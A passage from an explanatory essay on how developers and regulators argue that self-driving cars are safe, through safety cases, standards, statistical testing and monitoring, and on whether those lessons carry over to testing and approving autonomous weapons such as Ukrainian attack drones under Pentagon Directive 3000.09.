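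The crash statistics include none of this, because no car hit a child. Suppose one illegal pass in a thousand injures someone. There would then be a 98% chance that nineteen passes injured no one, and the company's record would show no injuries despite a dangerous fault. Crash statistics also miss a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

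The states' school transport directors estimate that human drivers pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year, so Waymo's cars may break this rule less often than people do. But every car in a fleet repeats a mistake until the company finds a fix that works, while a ticket can change how a human driver behaves.

### What only the road revealed

Cummings writes that designers anticipated only two of her four categories, missed detections and planning errors. The other two, false detections and the unexpected actions of other people, emerged once the cars were on real roads. The Tempe investigation shows that engineers knew about false detections by 2018, since Uber added its one-second delay because of them, but the engineers had learned about them from road tests.

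Since then, most surprises have been situations that nobody had described to the software precisely enough. They include a pedestrian trapped under the car after another driver's crash, and a police car weaving across a freeway to hold back traffic. Cummings concludes that developers who test only in simulation may never discover such faults.

This is true of the rarest faults but not of all of them. Liu and colleagues found several previously unknown situations that were dangerous for Autoware without taking it onto public roads. Developers should find such situations before road testing, while a crash would hurt nobody. Driving on real roads before launch does not find all the remaining faults either. Waymo drove on California's freeways for years before launch and still had its closed-lane incidents.

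## The safety case: combining the evidence into one argument

A developer needs several kinds of evidence, because each kind can miss some dangers. Nobody could tell from Waymo's injury statistics that its cars were passing stopped school buses, or from a proof about braking that a camera will miss a dark lorry. The developer also has to explain why the evidence is enough when combined, usually in a safety case. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), British guidance for companies that want to run cars without a safety driver, defines a safety case as documentation that makes "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the driving system meets its requirements and is free from unreasonable risk.

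A safety case consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the car stops before any stationary obstacle". The evidence includes proofs, test results and inspection records. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, usually by splitting the claim into smaller ones until a single piece of evidence can settle each one. Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

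DO-178C, the aviation software standard, is closer to a checklist than to a safety case. A checklist works well when its writers know which activities make that kind of product safe. A pass mark, such as 275 million miles without a death, is clear but covers only what the test measures.

The British engineering firm HORIBA MIRA advised against a prescriptive scheme for approving one class of automated vehicle because the technology was changing quickly and there was no standard method for showing that it was safe (*AV Safety and Security Abridged Report*, 2023). With a safety case, developers can choose their own methods but have to justify them. The assessor then has to use judgement, and two competent assessors may disagree about the same case.

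### A case for the braking car

Suppose the developer of the braking car claims that the car injures people no more often than human drivers do on dry roads, in daylight and at up to 20 m/s. A short case for this claim could rest on four smaller ones.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Full braking that starts in time stops the car before a stationary obstacle | Proof that h never falls below zero | The brakes achieve at least 6 m/s² |
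| At 20 m/s, the monitor triggers braking by a measured gap of 49 m, whatever the network commands | Verified monitor and switch | The sensors report the obstacle to within 2 m, and the brakes take hold within half a second |
| The car doesn't drive on wet roads | Tests of the rain detector | Rain in service looks like rain in the tests |
| All other dangers together cause injuries no more often than human drivers do | 3.9 million test miles without a reported injury | The software and roads stay the same, and failures are independent |

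If the first three claims hold, the car can't hit a stationary obstacle. The fourth covers everything else, such as a pedestrian who steps out or a car that cuts in.

Once the case is written down, a reviewer can look for its weak points. The proof assumes braking at 6 m/s², which the brakes achieve only if the rain detector works, so one faulty detector would undermine the first two claims as well as the third. If the camera misses an obstacle, the only evidence left is the test miles, so the reviewer might ask for a second kind of sensor. The benchmark is also too lenient, because the human injury rate used to calculate the 3.9 million miles includes driving at night and in the rain.

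Real safety cases are much larger. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) sets out model claims from the points of view of the whole transport service and of the vehicle's life from development to scrapping. For the braking car, the vehicle-life view would add a claim about maintenance, since worn tyres reduce the braking force that the proof assumes.

### What the main frameworks demand

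UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020, is a standard for safety cases. It lists many topics, and the developer has to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply. An independent assessor then has to evaluate the case. The developer must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show, once the system is in service, if a claim in the case was false. The standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular tests. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) explains that two older car standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, are insufficient at higher levels of automation. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, and ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation.

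Neither UL 4600 nor those older standards explain in detail how to argue that a trained network is safe. The University of York's method for this, AMLAS (2021), has six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces part of the argument from a template. For a network that detects pedestrians, the developer would first work out from the car's requirements how far away and how reliably the network must detect them. The developer would then argue that the training data contain enough night scenes, children and wheelchair users, and test the network on data its trainers had not used. AMLAS covers only the learned component, and York has a companion method, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*, for the complete machine in its surroundings.

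ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies similar ideas to AI in road vehicles. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, analyse its errors, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking during operation that it still is. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a provisional document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

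Waymo described its approach in 2023 in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, by Favarò and colleagues. The top claim of its safety case is the absence of unreasonable risk. Waymo sorts hazards by whether they come from the system's design, its driving behaviour or the running of the service, and sets acceptance criteria for each group. Outsiders can criticise the published method, but they would also need the evidence to judge the conclusion. They can't tell, for instance, what convinced Waymo that its cars would stop for school buses.

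The European aviation regulator, EASA, uses an approach closer to a checklist. Its 2024 concept paper covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It replaces line-by-line tracing with "learning assurance", numbered objectives for the data, the training process and the finished model's performance on new inputs. In November 2025 EASA proposed turning this guidance into formal specifications. A list of objectives makes applications easier to compare, but it depends on EASA already knowing what makes a trained network safe.

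### Where the law requires a safety case

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the EU's members, which also recognise one another's approvals. The other version is a template that the United States, China and Canada can choose to turn into national law.

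Both versions require a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and both use a competent and careful human driver as the standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. Guidance on structuring the case followed in November.

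The binding regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but governments have six months to object, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. The EU already has rules for fully automated vehicles. These rules, published on EUR-Lex, combine tests with documents in which the manufacturer must show that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

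Japan has since raised the concern that when a single network does everything from reading the camera to steering, investigators may be unable to find out why it made a mistake. A safety case for such a system is also hard to write, because the usual argument makes separate claims about each component, and this system has only one.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will let the government authorise cars that pass a "self-driving test" of whether they can drive safely and legally. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety principles, proposes judging cars by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, instead of by crash rates. Most of the Act takes effect only in late 2027. Until then, companies can apply to run pilots without a safety driver. The pilot guidance requires a documented safety case, which officials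 assess against the draft UN text. *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, adds that operators must maintain the case throughout the pilot.

Few companies have used the British scheme yet. A permit for driverless passenger services has been available since 15 May 2026, but Popa (2026) reports in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator in London had completed even the first stage by early September. The paid service that Uber and the British developer Wayve launched in September has a licensed driver in every car.

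The United States has no federal rule that requires a safety case. In July 2026 NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance, and it is taking comments until July 2027. The updated guidance may include a chapter on safety cases. Waymo has therefore had no federal duty to submit a safety case, even though it has driven far more driverless miles than any British operator.

### Authors who look for what they want to find

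On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry reported in 2009 that a careful one would have found the fire risk. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The people involved widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

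Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted engineers to try to show how the system could cause harm instead. She also pointed out that there was little research on whether safety cases improve safety.

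Defenders reply that a developer can fill in a checklist just as complacently, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to attack. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be shorter, to come from people who knew the aircraft, and to be called "risk cases". Some newer methods build Leveson's advice into the case. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes one by Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, in which engineers list what could prove each claim wrong in operation and use the list to decide what to monitor. For the braking car, they might record the deceleration at every hard stop and compare it with 6 m/s².

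Independent review helps only if the reviewers are willing to object. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ too. Leveson is right about the incentive, and the best remedy is probably to pay someone outside the project to try to refute the safety case.

### How sure anyone can be of the whole

Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the braking car's four sub-claims. If all the doubt comes from one fault that would make all four false, the assessor can also be 95% confident that all four hold. If no two could be false at once, the doubts add up to 20% and confidence falls to 80%. To guarantee 95% overall without knowing how the doubts overlap, the assessor would need 98.75% confidence in each. These figures don't include the chance that the list leaves out a danger.

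Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence in a whole safety case. Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017, found little evidence that any gave trustworthy results, and constructed examples in which they gave implausible ones. Zheng and colleagues still list combining different kinds of evidence as an unsolved problem. An assessor can accept a case without an overall number, as a court reaches a verdict without one, but then can't say how much a new piece of evidence should change the decision. Numbers are still useful for individual claims that can be measured, such as the rain detector's miss rate.

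### Keeping the case up to date

A safety case written before launch describes the software and roads of that time. If the developer retrains the braking network, the proof and the monitor still hold, but the test miles were driven with the old version and count only in part. If a supplier changes the tyres, the proof needs a new value for b. A clear structure makes it easier to find which claims a change affects. But *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that keeping a safety case up to date is mostly manual, costly and prone to error.

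Regulators have begun to require new evidence from vehicles on the road. Operators of British pilot schemes must report safety-relevant events within 24 hours of learning of them. But in *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the Department for Transport was still asking the public when a software change should require a new authorisation.

Researchers want to connect the monitoring data to the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) proposes that engineers revise the argument when a safety indicator crosses its limit, before the risk becomes unreasonable. Abeywickrama and colleagues attach a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, to a claim. If confidence falls below the minimum, the claim reopens, and engineers choose a new proof, a simulation or a manual review to repair it.

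The confidence has to come from somewhere. *A Subjective Logic-based method* calculates it from indicator data using subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1. In the standard version of this logic, r successful checks and s failures give

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

After eight successful checks and no failures, belief is 0.8 and uncertainty is 0.2. After 98 successes and no failures, belief is 0.98. A claim with no data has an uncertainty of 1, which distinguishes it from a claim that has often failed. But the formula treats all checks as equally informative, so thousands of easy miles can lower the calculated uncertainty even when little is known about how the system handles a rare danger.

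Good indicators are also hard to find. The European Commission tested some on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where guessing would score 0.5. This distance is useful for spotting trends across a fleet, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would still be false. *CUBICS* (2026), a study of how to estimate the performance of learned components, points out that most monitors report only whether a car has broken a limit, not how likely a failure is. The car may not even be able to determine whether it is raining, so it can't always identify which claim the data bear on.

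The automatic versions are still prototypes. Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the pre-deployment part, a program that rewrites the argument when certain verification results change. They demonstrated it on a made-up mission for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes such cases as hard to scale up, because live systems produce too much evidence and there are no common standards for handling it.

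Companies already use safety cases that people maintain by hand. The truck developer Aurora completed one before it began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. Waymo's trouble with closed lanes suggests that automation would help least with judging whether a fix is adequate. The company restricted freeway driving within a day of the May incidents, but then resumed it with fixes that proved inadequate. A program could have reopened the safety claim a few hours sooner, but someone would still have had to decide how much evidence was enough to close it.

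## The argument from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons

Many writers on defence expect autonomous weapons to repeat the history of self-driving cars, with long delays, surprising failures and too little evidence of safety. The comparison is easy to make because the modern self-driving car grew out of contests that the American military ran.

### From desert races to robotaxis

In 2000 the US Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The law, which DARPA (2006) quotes, asked for "unmanned remotely controlled technology", so a vehicle that a soldier steered from a distance would have counted. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, went further and offered prizes for vehicles that drove themselves, which it hoped would eventually replace people on dangerous jobs such as supply convoys.

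The first race, in March 2004, offered $1 million for driving 142 miles of desert in under ten hours. Fifteen vehicles took part. One hit a fence, another went into reverse when it reached sagebrush, and the best covered about seven miles before taking a hairpin turn too fast. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's car won $2 million, averaging 19 mph. The last contest, in 2007, added moving traffic and California's traffic rules in a mock city. Six of the 11 teams finished, according to DARPA (2014).

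DARPA kept the conditions manageable. In 2005 it gave the teams the exact route two hours before the start, set a speed for each stretch, and had a crew with a remote stop switch follow every vehicle. The vehicles had to cope with narrow gates, tunnels and a steep pass, but nobody tried to mislead them.

Technology companies made more use of the results than the Army did. Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, started Google's self-driving project in 2009. As the 2015 deadline approached, the Army's acquisition chief, Heidi Shyu, said that the Army would fall well short of the goal. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says* reports that she called the goal "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and difficult. Ground robots had been useful for particular jobs, such as dealing with roadside bombs.

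By 2017, commercial developers seemed far ahead of military ones. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare* (Cummings 2017), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, described an industry "on the verge of commercializing driverless cars around the world" while military work progressed slowly. Carmakers spent three times as much on research as aerospace and defence companies, and in 2015 Uber had hired 40 roboticists from one centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Cummings feared that defence companies would lose the engineers who could build and test safe weapons.

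Her forecast for cars was several years too early, and once the delays became obvious, writers on defence drew a different lesson. The Diplomat's January 2021 column *Militaries Are Planning for an Autonomous Revolution* treats the setbacks with cars as a sign of what armed forces will face. Air forces that plan to fill out their fleets with cheap drones might have to buy cheap crewed aircraft instead, and navies that expect robots to hunt submarines might need simple patrol ships.

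The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), treats self-driving cars as a model rather than a warning. Its committee chose them as a case study because they combine AI with a complex machine that can kill people, and it found the Air Force well behind commercial developers in monitoring, retraining and retesting such systems. In February 2026 Cummings again used the cars as a warning, arguing that weapons with AI will have the same reliability problems.

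### RAND's mileages in defence writing

RAND's figures for test mileage soon reached defence writing, often through people who sell simulators. Coley, Fulker and McConachie worked for XPI Simulation and the defence company Thales. Their paper, *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing* (2019), begins with RAND's figure of 8.8 billion miles, which they describe as the distance a car must drive to show that it is as safe as a human driver. This is slightly wrong, because RAND's figure for that was 275 million miles without a death, and the 8.8 billion miles are needed to measure the death rate precisely.

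They reason that nobody can drive that far, but a computer can run millions of simulations at once. They expect defence to gain even more from simulation than carmakers do, because military vehicles cost more to run and munitions cost far more than fuel. Applied Intuition's *Test & Evaluation for Autonomous Military Vehicles*, a blog post from another seller of simulation software, also says that real-world testing alone is not enough.

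In a 2022 opinion piece for C4ISRNET, Claudio Taraschi, who worked for the military simulation company BISim, quotes Toyota's then president, Akio Toyoda, as saying that total autonomy "will only be 100% accident-free" after at least 8.8 billion miles of testing. This misstates RAND's calculation. Over the 8.8 billion miles of RAND's test, cars with the same fatality rate as human drivers would be involved in about 96 deaths, and no amount of testing can show that a car will never crash.

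Taraschi then says that if cars need 8 billion miles, military ground vehicles need "exponentially more". That doesn't follow either. The number of trials depends on the failure rate the tester wants to demonstrate and the confidence required, and both can be the same for a simple machine and a complicated one. A battlefield does require trials in a wider variety of conditions, though, and results from one condition are less useful for predicting performance in another.

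The sellers of simulators have a point, since Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries. But simulation can provide the missing evidence only if it predicts what happens in reality, and this is harder to check for an enemy than for traffic. Coley and his co-authors accept that someone would have to compare the simulator with real observations before a regulator relied on it. They also describe the tactics of opposing forces as a new source of complexity. A 1985 NATO report had already found that procedures for validating missile simulations were generally lacking.

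### The argument, premise by premise

A careful version of the analogy doesn't need the 8.8 billion miles. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-driving cars took many years and hundreds of millions of miles to build up their safety record, although they drove on mapped roads among people who mostly try to avoid a crash.
2. Autonomous weapons will face deception, jamming and unfamiliar ground.
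3. Armed forces cannot gather comparable experience with these weapons before they need them.
4. People should therefore have less confidence in such weapons than in such cars, or give them narrower tasks.

The claim about cars is mostly right, but the number of miles needed depends on the harm being measured. Waymo still hasn't driven enough miles to show that its cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do, but IIHS found a large fall in injuries using less than a fifth of those miles. A weapon that fails often enough for its failures to be counted would also need far fewer trials than the largest figures suggest.

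The claim about enemies is the strongest part of the argument. Road tests can predict a car's future failure rate because tomorrow's traffic will resemble today's, but an enemy looks for the conditions in which a weapon fails and creates them. If a weapon attacks the wrong object whenever a certain decoy is present, and that decoy never appeared in testing, the weapon could have a perfect test record and still fail every time the enemy used the decoy in battle. The National Academies' *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023) also lists corrupted training data and cyberattacks among the dangers. The committee wants independent "red teams", groups that play the enemy, to attack the AI at every stage from training to use.

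Enemy jamming can also cut off human help completely. Robotaxis rely on remote staff when they get stuck, and even a short delay in the video feed can mislead those staff. Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* describes a Waymo operator who told a car to turn left because the light looked yellow in the feed, when it had already turned red. Armed forces have dealt with lost links for decades, and Cummings advises robotaxi companies to learn from drones that fly to a safe area or land by themselves when they lose contact.

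A learned system can do worse in an unfamiliar place even if nobody interferes with it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers train it on images from many climates but test it only in temperate Europe. After each field test, they adjust the system until it does better there. These adjustments can make it worse in the tropics, even though its training data included the tropics, and nobody finds out until someone uses it there. Waymo reduces this risk by going back to driving with a specialist on board in each new city, but an army may have to fight somewhere new within days.

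The claim about experience rests partly on how cars collect data. Some developers' cars record the moments when the AI and the human driver disagree, and engineers use the recordings to retrain the network. The National Academies committee points out that commercial systems for this are usually designed for a constant, fast connection to a data centre, which Air Force units near the front often won't have, especially in a crisis. A munition also destroys itself and any recording on board the first time it works as intended, so it can't build up recordings of the same task as a car can by driving through the same junction many times.

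### Fifty-nine firings

If an army fires a new missile 59 times and it works every time, the army can say with 95% confidence only that the missile is at least 95% reliable, so it might still fail once in every 20 firings. The reasoning is the same as for failure-free miles, because a missile that was exactly 95% reliable would have just under a 5% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of working all 59 times.

| Reliability to show, at 95% confidence | Firings needed with no failure | Firings needed with one failure |
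|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

At $1 million a missile, 299 firings would cost $299 million, so few armies would pay to show 99% reliability this way. If the testers divide the original 59 firings equally among desert, forest, snow and a town, each gets about 15. Fifteen successes in snow show only that the missile works there at least 82% of the time.

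The result also depends on what counts as a failure. A failure rate of 1 in 20 firings may be acceptable if the missile drops into the sea, but not if it hits a bus. To show that a weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target at most once in 1,000 encounters, testers need 2,995 encounters with civilian vehicles and no such mistake. Firings at a lone tank on an empty range don't count toward that total.

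An army can afford thousands of trials of target recognition. Testers can mount the missile's sensor and software under an aircraft and fly them past targets repeatedly without firing anything. For a drone that costs $500, even 299 real attacks would cost only about $150,000. But the army can't make the trials resemble the attacks of an enemy whose methods it doesn't know.

### Where the comparison is weak

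Weapons often operate in simpler surroundings than cars do. In her 2017 paper, Cummings called navigation "relatively straightforward" for a drone, which needs a map of routes, obstacles and no-fly zones, a satellite position, and a radar to confirm that the way is clear. A car has to track every nearby vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist and predict where each will be in a few seconds. Much of the sea is also simpler to navigate than a road. These differences are a strong objection to any forecast that drones and robot ships will be as slow to arrive as robotaxis, but the objection applies less well to choosing targets on land. Cummings thought it many times harder to identify a particular truck carrying particular people than to tell a car from a bicycle.

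Many weapons also have narrow tasks. Missiles have long been able to hit a fixed target on a military base. Israel's Harpy drone, from the late 1980s, circles until it detects a radar and then dives at it, without a person selecting the target. Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard such older weapons as predictable because their tracking is simple, and want new rules only for weapons that depend on modern AI. Cummings wrote in 2026 that most AI in weapons still follows hand-written rules. These examples limit the argument but don't refute it, because its conclusion already allows for narrow tasks.

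A third objection is that armies accept losses that no city would accept from its taxis. The Diplomat sees no reason why defence officials would tolerate a higher failure rate than civilian regulators do. That seems wrong for many tasks. If an ambush destroys a driverless supply truck, the army loses a truck, while an ambush on an ordinary convoy also kills the drivers. Gunners fire shells knowing that most will miss. A drone that reaches its target half the time can be a good weapon if it is cheap. But this tolerance covers wasted equipment and missed chances, not attacks on an army's own soldiers, and the laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians.

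Defenders of autonomous weapons can also argue that these weapons should be compared with soldiers and the weapons they use now. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces mistakenly killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in battle. An autonomous weapon with known faults could still be an improvement, just as Waymo's cars do better than average drivers even though they make mistakes that few people would make.

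Judging a machine against human performance is sound in principle. Waymo has a human benchmark, but armed forces publish no comparable rate of mistaken attacks per engagement, so nobody can say what error rate an autonomous weapon has to beat. An army could fill part of this gap by showing the same recorded scenes to soldiers and to the machine and counting the errors of each. The soldiers would be rested and safe, however, so the test would overstate how well they perform in battle.

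The most recent objection is that self-driving cars did arrive. The Diplomat's 2021 column discussed what would happen if autonomy led to dead ends. Five years later, Waymo runs a large commercial service with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. Anyone who concluded from the delays that machines could never handle busy streets was wrong, and a similar forecast about weapons deserves little trust.

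However, Waymo succeeded under conditions that an army rarely has. It chose which districts to serve, mapped them, opened them one at a time, kept people available to help, and could withdraw from roads that its cars handled badly. Its success therefore undermines predictions about what machines will be able to do, but doesn't make it easier to show in advance that a weapon is safe in a place where it has never operated.

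### Drones that finish the attack alone

The war in Ukraine provides some direct evidence. Both sides attack with small explosive drones, which pilots fly using video from an onboard camera. The link to the pilot often breaks in the last part of the flight, because the drone drops behind trees or hills and comes close to enemy jammers. With autonomous final guidance, the pilot still chooses the target and marks it on the screen, but software then steers the drone the rest of the way by keeping the target in the centre of the image, even if the link fails.

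Published hit rates for attack drones vary widely. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported in February 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a drone team in Ukraine and kept statistics, wrote later that year that 43% of his team's flights hit the intended target. The most quoted figures on autonomous guidance come from Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, who in March 2025 put the success rate at 10% to 20% without it and about 70% to 80% with it.

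If Bondar is right, a target that used to take about seven drones now takes one or two. A rise in the hit rate to 75% is a fivefold gain if the starting rate was 15%, but less than a twofold gain if it was Jajcay's 43%. These are field estimates rather than results from controlled trials, and crews may save the better drones for the targets that matter most or are easiest to hit. A controlled trial would send both kinds of drone against the same targets under the same jamming.

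Jamming is a reason to doubt that people can supervise an autonomous weapon, but it is also the main reason to want one, because it disrupts remote control more easily than it disrupts an onboard camera and processor. Autonomy isn't the only remedy, since both armies also fly drones controlled through a thin optical fibre that trails behind them. Radio jammers can't affect the fibre, so the pilot stays in control until impact.

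The hit rates are weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. Following an object that a pilot has marked is a much narrower task than finding one, and a count of hits doesn't measure how often the software drifted to a different object. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that Russia's Lancet, a drone that crashes into its target, reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting. They also list Ukraine's Saker Scout among the AI-enabled drones already in use. Arguing that such drones are safe would require knowing how often they attack the wrong thing, which neither army publishes.

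Armed forces can also gather a great deal of experience when the drones are cheap and the war is long, as in Ukraine. Pilots record their flights, and developers can change the software within weeks. This weakens the claim that weapons can never get as much real-world experience as self-driving cars. But the experience comes from one country's terrain and from two armies that keep adapting to each other, so it may transfer poorly to a jungle or a different enemy. Countries at peace have no comparable source of experience, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues worry that the need to test weapons in real combat could tempt governments to look for a conflict.

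### Cummings's case for certification

Cummings wants governments to test AI weapons far more rigorously, and she opposes an outright ban. Her 2026 paper begins with the crash patterns of self-driving cars. She argues that weapons that rely on computer vision will also detect things that aren't there, handle uncertainty badly and fail in ways that nobody has yet discovered. Because weapons move too fast for people to supervise each decision, she wants people to exercise control by certifying the system before anyone uses it, which she calls "meaningful human certification".

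For this she recommends physical test ranges, which are expensive, so governments and companies would share the cost, and participating countries would share the data. She considers sharing data important because airlines solved many early problems with cockpit automation in the 1990s by sharing accident reports, while self-driving car companies keep their lessons to themselves. She says the US government has cut its staff for testing AI, and she looks to the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to write specific test procedures in place of general principles.

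Test ranges would help most with faults that appear as soon as a machine meets real dust, glare and damaged equipment. They are less useful for measuring rare errors, because a range can stage only a limited number of encounters, and the people who run it can test only the tricks that they or their red teams have thought of. Similarly, a certificate covers only the test conditions and the software version that passed.

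Her argument against a ban is weaker. She says a ban is impractical because the same AI can run in a household device, an aircraft's route planner or a weapon. But a treaty can prohibit a use without prohibiting the technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chlorine as a weapon, although water companies use it every day. Her example of the Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines is stronger, because it shows that even a clear ban may not bind the countries most likely to use the weapon. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave.

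Cummings ranks uses of AI by how much harm they could do and how unpredictable the AI is, and puts weapons with generative AI at the top on both. She calls a system deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. By that definition many learned controllers are deterministic, because their weights stay fixed after training. The National Academies committee describes the difficulty better, saying that the calculation is usually predictable, but the sensor data are noisy, and a small change in them can produce an unexpected failure.

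She is most critical of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. She writes that it can't reliably do mathematics, reason about space or check its own work, and concludes that it is highly unsuitable for weapons. The studies she cites date from 2020 to 2024 and mostly concern GPT-4 and earlier systems. She writes that GPT-4 reaches at best 53% accuracy on spatial tasks, but the study she cites for this figure is about programs that turn text into pictures.

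Much of this is out of date. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a mathematical problem from 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In March 2026, leading models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive puzzles. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

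Consistency has improved less than peak ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

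These questions overstate the everyday error rate, because the researchers chose questions that some model had already answered wrongly. An enemy would choose its decoys in much the same way. Cummings's conclusion about generative AI in weapons is therefore still reasonable for any task that depends on recognising targets, even though current models have made most of her evidence out of date.

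## How armed forces test and approve autonomous systems

The United States already requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before its forces can use them. The rules are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012, last revised in January 2023. Approval depends partly on test results, so the directive as written resembles the certification that Cummings wants.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

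The directive classifies weapons by what people still do after switching them on. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the categories. The directive's definition of autonomous weapons is the usual one, and it includes weapons that an operator watches and can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. The Ukrainian drones that finish an attack on a target their pilot has marked would count as semi-autonomous.

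Every weapon must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander has to assess the surroundings and decide to use the weapon, but the weapon may then operate alone, without a person approving each shot.

Developers must verify and validate the hardware and software, and testers must then test the whole weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive opponent using plausible countermeasures. If the weapon can't finish its attack within the commander's intended time and area, it must stop or request further instructions. After a software change, testers must repeat earlier tests to check that the safety features still work, and must test any new operating state. This rule suits a hand-written program with a list of states, but it is harder to apply to a neural network, because retraining can change all the weights at once and there is no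 list of states to compare.

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces can field it. The first approval comes from the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The second comes from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

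Many weapons don't need this senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship against sudden attack. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need, but can't waive the separate legal review.

Supervision by an operator is a weak reason to exempt defensive weapons from a review of how often they mistake their targets. The exemption is understandable, because these weapons have to react within seconds and usually face simple targets. But during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified both aircraft as missiles, and its crews had little time to check the classifications.

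The 2023 version of the directive was still in force in mid-2026. Congress has so far added only reporting duties. Under a 2023 law, the secretary of defense must tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive and explain it. A later law requires a yearly report until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

### Britain's rules for all military AI

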